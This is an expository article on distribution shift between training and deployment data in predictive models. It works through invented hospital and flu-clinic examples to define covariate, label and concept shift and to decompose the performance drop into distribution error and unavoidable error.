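# Distribution shift between training and deployment: measuring, detecting and correcting it in predictive models

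## What a predictor is fitted to do

Distribution shift is a difference between the data people use to build a predictive model and the data they later apply it to. A predictive model, or predictor, is a rule that takes the known facts of a case and returns a guess about an unknown one. Banks use predictors to estimate whether borrowers will default, email services to detect spam, and hospitals to judge which patients will soon be readmitted. An engineer fits the rule to past cases with known outcomes. How well it works on new cases depends on how closely they resemble the past ones.

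For example, hospital A might want to predict which patients will return within thirty days of discharge. The inputs, X, are the facts on record at discharge. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient returns and 0 if not. To keep the arithmetic simple, X here is just the number of admissions in the past year. Hospital A fits a predictor f to its own records and gives it to hospital B, where nurses' home visits halve the return rate of the most frequently admitted patients. The table gives invented figures for both hospitals.

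| Admissions in the past year | Share of patients, A and B | Return within 30 days, A | Return within 30 days, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| One or two | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Three or more | 10% | 60% | 30% |

A joint distribution of X and Y assigns a probability to every combination of input and outcome. The training distribution, P, is the one that produced the training records at A. The deployment distribution, Q, is the one that produces the cases to which f is applied at B. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. This example is a concept shift, because the mix of patients stays the same but the link between input and outcome changes for one group.

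To compare predictors, the hospital needs a price for mistakes. A loss function sets one for each pair of true outcome and prediction. The zero-one loss charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The squared loss charges the square of the difference between the two. As *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out, a loss need not be symmetric: a missed readmission may well cost more than a needless follow-up call. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss under a distribution:

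R_P(f) = E_P[loss(Y, f(X))]

R_Q(f) is the same average under Q. With zero-one loss, the risk is the share of patients for whom f is wrong. Textbooks also call this risk the population risk, the expected risk or the generalization error.

### The best possible predictor

Suppose for a moment that hospital A knew P exactly. The best rule would then follow from P and the loss alone. For each input x, choose the prediction with the lowest expected loss among patients who share that x. The resulting rule is the Bayes-optimal predictor for P, written f_P*. The proof that no rule beats it takes two lines. For any other predictor f and any input x,

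E_P[loss(Y, f_P*(x)) | X = x] ≤ E_P[loss(Y, f(x)) | X = x],

because f_P* takes the minimum at every x. Averaging both sides over the inputs gives

R_P(f_P*) ≤ R_P(f).

The argument requires the rival f to use the same inputs, since a rule that also used whether the patient lives alone could split the groups more finely and might do better. The argument also takes every expectation under P, so it doesn't establish anything about Q.

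The best predictor, f_P*, depends on the loss. Under zero-one loss, the expected loss of predicting class y is 1 − P(Y = y | X = x), so the best choice is the most probable class. At hospital A that means "no return" for the first two groups and "return" for the third. This rule is wrong for 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 17.5% of patients. That error rate is the Bayes error, which no model can reduce without new inputs. If the loss from a missed readmission is five times the loss from a needless call, the best rule flags any patient whose chance of return exceeds one in six, which now includes the second group.

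Under squared loss the best prediction is the conditional mean, m(x) = E_P[Y | X = x]. For any other guess t,

E_P[(Y − t)² | X = x] = E_P[(Y − m(x))² | X = x] + (m(x) − t)²,

since the cross term averages to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on t, and the second vanishes only at t = m(x). For a yes-or-no outcome, the conditional mean is the probability of return, so f_P* outputs 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60 for the three groups. The logarithmic loss, which charges minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, leads to the same three numbers.

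In practice, a hospital does not know P. It has n records, and its engineers pick f from some family of rules to minimize the empirical risk, the average loss over those records. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as a proxy for minimizing the unknown population risk. The fitted rule can fall short of f_P* because the family is too narrow to contain it, or because the engineers picked the wrong member of the family based on a finite sample. A richer family reduces the first shortfall, and more records reduce the second. The Bayes-optimal predictor remains unattainable in practice, and *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) explicitly treats it as a theoretical reference that need not be computable or learnable. It is still useful for studying shift, because if f_P* does badly at hospital B, the cause cannot be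 a shortage of data from A or a weak model.

### What a random held-out test measures

Most standard learning theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that, given P, one record carries no further information about another, which can fail when two records describe stays by the same patient. Identical distribution means that every record, past or future, comes from the same P, which can fail when records come from a new hospital.

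The loss on the training records is a poor guide even to R_P. A rule that only memorizes its training examples is perfect on them but no better than guessing on anything else (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). The usual remedy is to set aside a random part of the records before fitting and compute the average loss on that part afterwards. Because the engineers fixed f without these records, the average is an unbiased estimate of R_P(f), and it converges to R_P(f) as the held-out set grows.

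For zero-one loss on n held-out cases, the standard deviation of the estimate is at most √(0.25/n). Getting it down to 0.01 therefore takes about 2,500 cases, and 95% confidence of being within 0.01 takes about 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any sample size, requires roughly 15,000. These figures apply to one predictor and a fresh test set. If an engineer tries twenty predictors on the same set, at least one may get a misleading score. If the engineer designs the next predictor after seeing the last result, the set is no longer a true test set. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, makes better use of scarce records, but every part still comes from P.

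Random shuffling makes the held-out records resemble the training records, even if future records differ. If hospital A tests its zero-one rule on 10,000 held-out patients, it will measure an error rate of about 17.5%, give or take 0.8 percentage points. At hospital B the same rule is wrong for 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 20.5% of patients. Testing on a million patients from A would narrow the margin to 0.08 points, but the estimate would still be three points too low for B. More training data from A would not help either, because the rule is already f_P*, the best predictor for A. Predicting "no return" for everybody at B is wrong for only 16.5% of patients. The error rate of A's rule at B is four points higher, and that gap is its distribution error.

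Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, puts the general relation in one line:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f),

where Δ(f) is the price of changing distributions. Classical theory bounds the difference between the empirical risk and R_P(f). It does not bound Δ(f), the performance drop from training to deployment. Terminology varies on this point, and *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) uses "distributional error" for the rise in a model's error, which is the performance drop and not the distribution error just described.

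Even a very large sample from P cannot reveal Δ(f) indirectly without some assumption that ties Q to P. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme example of classifying cats and dogs when the pictures stay the same but all the labels swap. No number of old labelled pictures or new unlabelled ones would let us distinguish this case from one in which nothing changed.

The same textbook recounts a less fanciful case, in which a startup wasted money developing a blood test for a disease mainly of older men. The company had samples from patients, but blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so it used students as the healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without detecting the disease at all. Its accuracy on a random held-out sample would also have been nearly perfect, because the controls in that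 sample would have been students too.

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, measured accuracy across eleven datasets with natural shifts, such as a change of country or of image style. Standard models averaged 88.7% on new cases from the training distribution and 65.2% on shifted cases. Researchers choose such datasets because they are hard, so this gap does not predict the drop in any particular deployment, but it does show that high accuracy on the training distribution does not guarantee similar accuracy after a shift.

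### Support and calibration

Now suppose that hospital A treats only adults and hospital B also has a children's ward. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability (positive density, for continuous inputs), so children lie outside the support of P. Since R_P(f) is an average over adults, f's output for a child does not affect it. Two predictors that agree on every adult have the same risk at A and the same score on any held-out test there, even if they disagree on every child. Even f_P* is undetermined for children, because its definition fixes it only up to a set of inputs with probability zero. Corrections that use importance weights, the ratio of an example's probability under Q to its probability under P, also fail here because a child's weight would be infinite.

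Calibration concerns predictors that output probabilities, and it matters because staff act on the numbers. In the example that Kumar and colleagues use, a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.1 probability of flu. If the model is calibrated, about 100 of them have it. Formally, f is calibrated with respect to P if, among cases drawn from P that receive the same output, each outcome occurs as often as that output implies:

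P(Y = y | f(X)) = f(X)_y,

where f(X)_y is the probability that f gives to outcome y. Calibration is not the same thing as accuracy. A model that gave every patient at hospital A the overall return rate of 19.5% would be perfectly calibrated and of no use for choosing whom to call.

A model that is calibrated with respect to P may be miscalibrated on another distribution. The f_P* for squared loss is calibrated at A, because its outputs are the true conditional probabilities there. At B it still gives 0.60 to patients with three or more admissions, but only 30 in every 100 of them come back. Engineers often calibrate a model by rescaling its outputs on held-out data, but that data comes from P, so the adjustment has the same limit as the held-out test. Kumar and colleagues report that models they had calibrated this way were usually very miscalibrated on shifted data.

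### Early work on the problem

Economists were at work on one version of the problem in the 1970s. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, which *Econometrica* published in 1979, asked what happens when the available sample is not a random draw from the population of interest. Surveys record wages only for women who have jobs, while the economist may want the wage that any woman would earn. In the terms used here, P covers women in work and Q covers all women. For the women in the sample,

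E[wage | X, in work] = Xβ + E[U | X, in work],

where β holds the coefficients of the population wage equation and U stands for unmeasured influences on wages. If the influences that draw women into work also affect their pay, the last term is not zero. An ordinary regression leaves it out, and the estimated coefficients absorb it. Having children may then appear to lower a woman's wage when it affects only whether she works.

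Heckman estimated each woman's probability of being in the sample, computed the missing term from it, and added that term to the regression. This method requires some data on women outside the sample and an assumption about the distribution of the unmeasured influences, which Heckman took to be normal. Using a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44, he found important selection bias in estimates of labor supply but little in estimates of hourly wages. According to Heckman, the accepted practice until then had been to mention the problem in the text but ignore it in the estimates.

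In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation of outcome to input does not. The general problem got its name from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), in which Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues defined dataset shift as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and test. They noted that textbook methods assume there is no such difference. Their recurring example was a spam filter that took years to develop while the spam changed. In one chapter, Shimodaira and Takafumi Kanamori showed that ordinary maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, is heavily biased under covariate shift when the model is too simple to express the true relation. Weighting the training examples by the ratio of deployment to training density removes the bias as the sample grows,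 but tends to make the estimates more variable in small samples.

Earlier work mostly treated shift as a problem of getting the estimates right. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also made it a safety problem, by drawing attention to the model's confidence. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, often with high confidence. A medical classifier could likewise give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case for human review. The paper therefore set two aims for a model under a new distribution. The model should often perform well, and when it performs badly there should be some sign of this, so that the system can act conservatively or ask a person. The paper also assumed that the operator would have plenty of labelled data at training time but little or none after deployment, and so could not simply repeat the held-out test. *Bridging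 Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) makes the connection more detailed by pairing particular causes of shift with particular safety problems, so that methods for one can serve the other.

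## Identifying what can change between training and deployment

Hospital A's rule failed at hospital B because one group of patients returned less often. If B had instead admitted more of the frequent patients, or kept its records differently, the rule might have failed for another reason and needed another remedy. To sort such cases, statisticians split the joint distribution into two factors and ask which of them changed. There are two ways to make the split:

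P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X, Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

The joint distribution of a patient's inputs x and outcome y equals both p(x)p(y | x) and p(y)p(x | y). The first product corresponds to drawing the inputs and then an outcome given those inputs, and the second to drawing the outcome first. Any of the four factors can change between training and deployment while the other factor in its product stays fixed.

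In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not:

Q(X, Y) = P(Y|X) Q(X)

In the opening chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey considers a model that estimates a person's five-year risk of lung cancer from their smoking habits. A public smoking ban reduces the number of heavy smokers but doesn't change the risk that goes with a given habit. The overall rate of lung cancer still falls, so a change in P(Y) alone does not establish label shift.

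In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not:

Q(X, Y) = P(X|Y) Q(Y)

Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and that fever occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 20% of the rest. Among feverish patients, the share with flu is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31%. Then an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 30%, while flu causes fever as often as before. Among feverish patients the share is now 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63%, and a predictor that still answers 31% is badly wrong. In general,

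Q(y|x) = P(y|x) × [Q(y) / P(y)] / c(x),

where c(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) too, unless the inputs already settle the outcome with certainty.

In the pure form of concept shift, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not:

Q(X, Y) = Q(Y|X) P(X)

A new definition of the outcome can have the same effect as the home visits at hospital B. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) cites the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction, so the same patient could get a different label.

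In the remaining case, P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same, as when new imaging equipment makes the same disease look different. This usually changes P(Y|X) as well.

### Why causal direction matters

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) adds a causal condition to these formulas. Under it, covariate shift can occur only where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift only where the outcome causes the inputs. The paper's examples are card fraud, where the user's behavior determines whether there is fraud, and diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms.

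The condition makes sense if how often a cause occurs does not affect how it produces its effect, which Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call the independence of cause and mechanism. A smoking ban does not change the biology of lung cancer, so P(Y|X) holds. In an epidemic, flu becomes more common but still produces fever in the same way, so P(X|Y) holds and P(Y|X) does not. A model that predicts disease from symptoms will therefore go wrong when the disease becomes more common, while a model that predicts disease from its causes need not go wrong when those causes do. An ordinary held-out test will not reveal this difference because, as Storkey points out, a model of P(Y|X) can do well in either case as long as nothing changes.

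For images, Castro and colleagues suggest a simple test of causal direction, which is to ask whether digitally editing the image before it was labeled would have changed the label. It would change a doctor's outline of a tumor, but not a laboratory result. The same photographs of skin can therefore belong to either type of problem. The disease causes the image if Y is the biopsy result, but the image causes the label if Y is a doctor's verdict from looking at the photograph. The direction is less clear in some cases, such as when labels come from radiology reports whose writers had also seen blood tests. Inputs and outcome may also share a cause, as they probably do at Hospital A, where chronic illness leads to both past and future admissions.

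Causal direction is a good guide to what will stay fixed, but it seems better to leave it out of the definitions. Suppose a bank balances the classes for a fraud model by training it on every fraudulent payment and a random one in a hundred legitimate ones. Because the bank selected on the outcome alone, P(X|Y) is the same in its training data as in live payments, and only P(Y) differs. This is label shift, even if behavior causes fraud. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) defines label shift by its formula and treats outcomes causing the inputs as common but not required.

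### Conflicting names

Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers were using the same name for different concepts, and sometimes several names for the same concept. Most of the definitions of covariate shift they collected keep P(Y|X) fixed or don't mention it, but one requires it to change. Another paper gave two definitions that were not equivalent.

Label shift is still confused with covariate shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) unchanged. P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over the inputs, so if P(Y|X) is fixed, P(Y) can change only if P(X) does. The definition therefore describes covariate shift. The concluding summary of Moreno-Torres and colleagues contains the same error, which contradicts their own formal definition.

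The term "concept shift" is now used more loosely. For problems where the inputs cause the outcome, Moreno-Torres and colleagues require P(X) to stay fixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, divide shifts into X-shifts and Y|X-shifts, and accept that real cases contain both. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, count any change in P(Y|X) as concept shift, even if P(X) also changes. They also include new classes, such as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is used on a fox.

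The broad sense, in which concept shift is any change in P(Y|X), suits deployment better because P(X) rarely stays exactly the same. However, it puts a flu epidemic in the same category as a new definition of flu. Knowing the new frequency of flu is enough to correct the predictor in an epidemic, but not after a redefinition. Because usage varies so much, a paper's formula is a safer guide than its terms.

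Several factors can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside as rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues consider them more common than not in healthcare. One manageable combination is factorizable joint shift, which Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyzes for outcomes of any type:

Q(x, y) / P(x, y) = u(x) v(y)

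This amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. It would happen if flu became three times as common and the clinic also began turning away half of the people without a fever.

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes a real case of several shifts occurring together. The researchers tested their model on cases from Duke University, Emory University and the company iCAD. In the Duke test set, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory and 447 of 449 from iCAD. The Emory patients were younger than those at Duke, and the iCAD patients were older. Castro and colleagues list five kinds of shift in medical imaging: changes in the patients, the frequency of disease, the labelling policy, the appearance of the disease and the scanner. The breast-mass researchers judged all five relevant to their data.

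### Causes of shift

A cause of shift is different from a kind of shift, since one cause can produce several kinds. Biased selection shows this most clearly. Let s(x, y) be the chance that a case from the deployment population enters the training data, and let s̄ be its average. Then

P(x, y) = Q(x, y) × s(x, y) / s̄.

If s is the same for every case, there is no shift. If s depends only on x, it cancels out of P(Y|X), and the result is covariate shift. If it depends only on y, the result is label shift. If it depends on both, any kind of shift can result.

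A bank, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans. If the bank chose borrowers using only the recorded inputs, P(Y|X) is the same among borrowers as among all applicants. But loan officers may also have relied on unrecorded impressions. Approved applicants may then be more likely to repay than rejected ones with the same recorded inputs, and the bank faces a concept shift when it applies a model trained on borrowers to all applicants. Heckman's sample of working women was also selected partly on unrecorded factors related to the outcome.

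Differences in time and place have equally varied effects. The terrain in satellite images can change with the season or region, and a policy can change who comes to a hospital. Record-keeping can change too. According to Butler and colleagues, COVID-19 didn't have its own diagnosis code until April 2020, and earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

A change in how data are measured can alter a model's inputs even when the people or things they describe stay the same. A model may learn from body mass index as measured by clinic staff and then receive figures that patients report themselves. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, call one version of this subspace mapping, in which the objects are the same but an unknown change of coordinates separates the old features from the new. Investigators can easily mistake a change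 in measurement for a change in the patients. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs look different. Investigators try importance weights, the remedy for covariate shift, with little success. They then discover that the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

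Adversaries, such as spammers and fraudsters, change their behavior to get past the model, which can cause any kind of shift. People can also change the data by acting on the model's predictions.

### Subgroups and unfamiliar inputs

Often the training and deployment populations contain the same subgroups in different proportions. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) writes this subpopulation shift as a change of weights in a mixture:

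P(x, y) = Σ α_k P_k(x, y)

Q(x, y) = Σ β_k P_k(x, y)

P_k is the distribution within subgroup k, and α_k and β_k are the subgroup's shares of the two populations. Suppose a model is right for 95% of adults and 70% of children. If one patient in ten is a child, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. If half are children, it is 82.5%, although nothing has changed within either group.

A change in the mix of subgroups, such as children and adults, can produce different kinds of shift. If the inputs include each patient's age, the mix of ages is part of P(X), and the change is a covariate shift. If age is missing and children have different outcomes from adults with the same recorded inputs, P(Y|X) changes for the patients as a whole, which is a concept shift. If the subgroups are the outcome classes themselves, the change is a label shift.

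Deployment data may also contain inputs outside the support of P. P(Y|X) is undefined for those inputs, so it makes no sense to ask whether it changed there. Liu and colleagues therefore compare P(Y|X) with Q(Y|X) only over inputs that both distributions contain. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) counts the loss from rare or unseen inputs separately from the loss due to changes in P(Y|X). Tasche assumes that any event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q, and calls this assumption rather strong.

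*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example of covariate shift in which a vision model is trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. The classification is reasonable because a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian at night. But if no training picture resembles a night scene, the night pictures lie outside the support of P, like the children at hospital B.

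### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Shortly after deployment, the operator usually has many new inputs but few or no outcomes. Suppose the share of patients with a fever at the flu clinic has risen from 26% to 38%. At least three explanations fit this increase exactly.

| Explanation | Share of all patients with flu | Share of feverish patients with flu |
|---|---|---|
| Flu has become more common (label shift) | 30% | 63% |
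| More people with fevers come in, whatever the cause (covariate shift) | 13% | 31% |
| Another virus now gives a fever to a third of the patients without flu (concept shift) | 10% | 21% |

More temperature readings would not help anyone choose between the explanations. Tasche (2023) states in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that inputs alone cannot distinguish joint distributions with the same P(X), so the new class frequencies remain unknown without further assumptions. Tasche also finds that factorizable joint shift, a more flexible assumption that covers both label shift and covariate shift, leaves the class frequencies undetermined unless the analyst adds other constraints.

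Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an explanation. If 90% of the patients had a fever, label shift alone could not explain it, because only 80% would have one even if everybody had flu. Covariate shift is harder to rule out, since it is compatible with any distribution of inputs within the training support.

To choose among the explanations, the clinic needs outcomes or knowledge of what happened. If it tested 100 feverish patients for flu, it would expect about 63, 31 or 21 positive results, depending on which explanation is right. Knowing that flu causes fever also helps, because covariate shift would then need a special reason, such as a new rule that sends feverish people to this clinic. But this knowledge doesn't help the clinic choose between a flu epidemic and the arrival of another virus, since both are consistent with flu causing fever.

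### Naming the expected shift

Since the inputs alone will not reveal the kind of shift, the person responsible for a model has to work out beforehand what is likely to change. Castro and colleagues advise reconstructing how the data came about and drawing the result as a causal diagram. Butler and colleagues recommend starting from the prediction task and the places where people will use the model. They also warn that causal diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, so clinicians as well as engineers should take part. Their advice suggests the following questions:

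1. What does the model predict, from which inputs, and where and when will people use it?
2. How did cases get into the training data? Did selection depend on the inputs, the outcome or both?
3. Do the inputs cause the outcome, does the outcome cause the inputs, or do they share a cause?
4. Which subgroups or outcomes will be more common in deployment, and does the model have the inputs to recognize those subgroups?
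5. Will anyone measure the inputs differently, or define or record the outcome differently?
6. Will a treatment, a policy or an adversary change what happens to cases with the same inputs?
7. Which inputs or outcomes in deployment are missing from the training data?

If the engineers at hospital A had asked the staff at hospital B these questions, they would have heard about the home visits and could have predicted the concept shift.

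## Calculating the distribution error

Hospital A's best rule was wrong for 20.5% of patients at hospital B, three percentage points more than at A. That increase is the performance drop. The rule's distribution error was four points, because it is measured against B's best rule, which was wrong for 16.5% of patients at B.

The term "distribution error" has no single standard definition, and the performance drop goes by several names. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, call it the "distribution gap". *Learning Algorithm Generalization Error Bounds via Auxiliary Distributions* (2022) has "mismatched generalization error" for cases where training and test data come from different distributions. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, come closer to the definition below. They take the best predictor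 for P from a fixed family of rules, ask how much worse it does under Q than the family's best predictor for Q, and call the difference a necessary cost. Without the restriction to a family, the definition is

Distribution error = R_Q(f_P*) − R_Q(f_Q*).

It cannot be negative, because no predictor has a lower risk under Q than f_Q*.

### Splitting the performance drop

Adding and subtracting R_Q(f_Q*) splits the performance drop of f_P* into two parts:

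R_Q(f_P*) − R_P(f_P*) = [R_Q(f_P*) − R_Q(f_Q*)] + [R_Q(f_Q*) − R_P(f_P*)]

The first bracket is the distribution error. The second is the change in unavoidable error, meaning the error that, as *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) puts it, no model can overcome. For the hospitals, in percentage points,

20.5 − 17.5 = (20.5 − 16.5) + (16.5 − 17.5) = 4 − 1.

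The home visits made B's patients slightly easier to predict, which offset one of the four points. The offset would be complete if the return rate of patients with no earlier admissions were also lower at B, at 5% instead of 10%. A's rule would then be wrong for 17.5% of patients at B, the same as at A, but B's best rule would be wrong for only 13.5%. The drop would be zero, but the distribution error would still be four points. A model may therefore no longer be the best one available even if its error rate hasn't changed.

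A fitted model f adds an error of its own, because it is rarely identical to f_P*:

R_Q(f) = R_Q(f_Q*) + [R_Q(f_P*) − R_Q(f_Q*)] + [R_Q(f) − R_Q(f_P*)]

| Part of the deployment risk | Formula | Does more data from P reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error | R_Q(f_Q*) | No |
| Distribution error | R_Q(f_P*) − R_Q(f_Q*) | No |
| Remaining error of the fitted model | R_Q(f) − R_Q(f_P*) | Usually, if P and Q share support |

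More records from A, and the richer models they allow, bring f closer to f_P*, so f's error rate at B approaches 20.5%, not 16.5%. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) shows that, under squared loss and with P(Y|X) unchanged, the remaining error under Q is at most the remaining error under P times the largest importance weight. If no kind of patient is more than three times as common at B as at A, a remaining error of 0.01 at A becomes at most 0.03 at B.

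When P(Y|X) changes, the remaining error can be negative. Suppose hospital A has so few records that its engineers settle for predicting "no return" for every patient. This prediction is wrong for 19.5% of patients at A, where the best rule is wrong for 17.5%. At B, it is wrong for 16.5% of patients, while A's best rule is wrong for 20.5%. With more data from A, the engineers would find A's best rule, and the error rate at B would rise.

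Nobody knows f_P* or f_Q* outside invented examples, so analysts have to estimate these quantities or bound them. Any model's risk under Q is an upper bound on R_Q(f_Q*). This bound applies to the results of Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, and chance could explain only about one point. Tuning to the old test sets did not seem to be the cause either, since newer models, which had had the most opportunity for such tuning, lost less accuracy than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

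Any increase in unavoidable error from harder images can't be the main reason for the largest drops in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5% on the new images, and a much simpler model's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The best model's result means that the unavoidable error on the new images is at most about 4.5%. A rise in unavoidable error can therefore explain no more than about 4.5 of the 12.5 points that the simpler model lost.

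Estimating the distribution error is harder because it takes enough labelled deployment data to find a good predictor for Q. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* describes a model that predicted employment correctly for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. A modest labelled sample is enough to show this drop. Finding out how much of it a model trained on Maryland data would avoid requires enough of that data to train one, which was not available in the paper's example.

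### A two-feature example

The distribution error can be much larger than in the hospital example. Suppose Y is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a predictor sees two features, A and B, that are also 0 or 1. Feature A equals Y 75% of the time in both distributions. Feature B equals Y 90% of the time under P but only 20% of the time under Q. Given Y, the two features are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

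| Which features match Y | Probability under P | Probability under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.675 | 0.15 |
| Only A | 0.075 | 0.60 |
| Only B | 0.225 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.025 | 0.20 |

When the two features agree under P, their shared value is almost always right (0.675 against 0.025). When they disagree, B is right three times as often as A (0.225 against 0.075). The best predictor for P therefore always follows B and ignores A, even though A is informative. Under Q, the shared value is wrong more often than right when the features agree, and A is nearly always right when they disagree. The best predictor for Q therefore always predicts the opposite of B.

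| Rule | Risk under P | Risk under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Follow B | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Reverse B | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Follow A | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best training predictor's risk rises from 0.10 in training to 0.80 in deployment, which is much worse than a coin toss. The distribution error accounts for 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 of this 0.70 increase. The other 0.10 is the rise in unavoidable error, from 0.10 to 0.20, because a feature that is wrong 80% of the time is less informative than one that is right 90% of the time.

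Feature B is unstable, meaning that its relation to the outcome differs between environments, such as hospitals or years. Following A alone is 0.15 worse than the best rule under P, but only 0.05 worse under Q. B would still score better on a random held-out test, and a larger test would only make that result more certain. Zhao gives a similar example with a "core" and a "spurious" feature, and points out that if the spurious feature has the same correlation with the outcome in every training environment, the data do not show that it is unstable. *GRIT* (2025) separates the effect of changes in unstable features from that of changes in how often each value of the stable features occurs. A predictor that uses only stable features avoids the first effect, but the second can still change its risk.

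The size of the distribution error depends on how far B's relation to Y moves. Let q be the rate at which B matches Y under Q:

| Match rate q | Best rule under Q | Distribution error of following B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | Follow B | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Follow A | 0.75 − q |
| 0.25 or less | Reverse B | 1 − 2q |

If q falls only from 0.90 to 0.80, the risk of following B doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, but no other rule does better. This concept shift therefore lowers performance but causes no distribution error.

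### How the loss affects the result

Under zero-one loss, a change in P(Y|X) causes distribution error only where it changes the best answer. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) gives a formula for how far any two-class predictor falls short of the best one. Applied to f_P*, it becomes

Distribution error = 2 E_Q[ |Q(Y = 1|X) − ½| × D(X) ],

where D(x) is 1 if f_P* and f_Q* give different answers for x, and 0 if they agree. At hospital B the rules differ only for patients with three or more admissions, who make up 10% of the total and return 30% of the time. The formula gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04, the same four points as before.

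A concept shift caused by faulty labels can leave the best classifications unchanged. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019), which calls a pure concept shift "posterior drift", lists differences in labelling accuracy as one cause. Suppose that annotators flip 10% of the training labels at random and that the deployment labels are correct. An input whose true probability of Y = 1 is 0.9 then has a probability of 0.82 in the training data. The flips move probabilities toward one half but never past it, so the best classification of each input stays the same.

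A predictor that outputs probabilities does not escape so easily. Under squared loss the distribution error is

E_Q[ (m_P(X) − m_Q(X))² ],

where m_P and m_Q are the conditional means under the two distributions. Any change in the conditional mean that affects deployment inputs now adds to the error. For the input with faulty labels the addition is 0.08² = 0.0064.

Logarithmic loss gives a similar result. The distribution error is then the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of P(Y|X) from Q(Y|X), a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) measures training and test error by this divergence, which leaves out the unavoidable error, and proves that concept shift sets a minimum for the sum of the two errors, whatever the model. Frequently admitted patients have a 60% chance of return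 at hospital A and a 30% chance at B. A model that outputs 0.60 is right for A and wrong for B, and a compromise such as 0.45 is wrong for both. So a flexible model that fits P perfectly must have some error under Q.

### When the distribution error is zero or undefined

Under covariate shift, the distribution error is zero if the deployment inputs all lie within the support of P and the model can take any form. The best prediction for each input depends only on the loss and P(Y|X), and neither has changed.

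The performance drop can still be large. Suppose hospital C has the same return rates as hospital A but sicker patients, with 30% having no earlier admissions, 40% having one or two, and 30% having three or more. A's best rule is wrong for 10%, 25% and 40% of patients in these groups, so its error rate at C is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 25%, up from 17.5%. Retraining on C's data would not remove any of this 7.5-point rise, which is unavoidable with the recorded inputs, but adding a new, informative input might. Hanneke and Kpotufe note that if the model must come from a restricted family, the best member for P can differ from the best for Q even under covariate shift.

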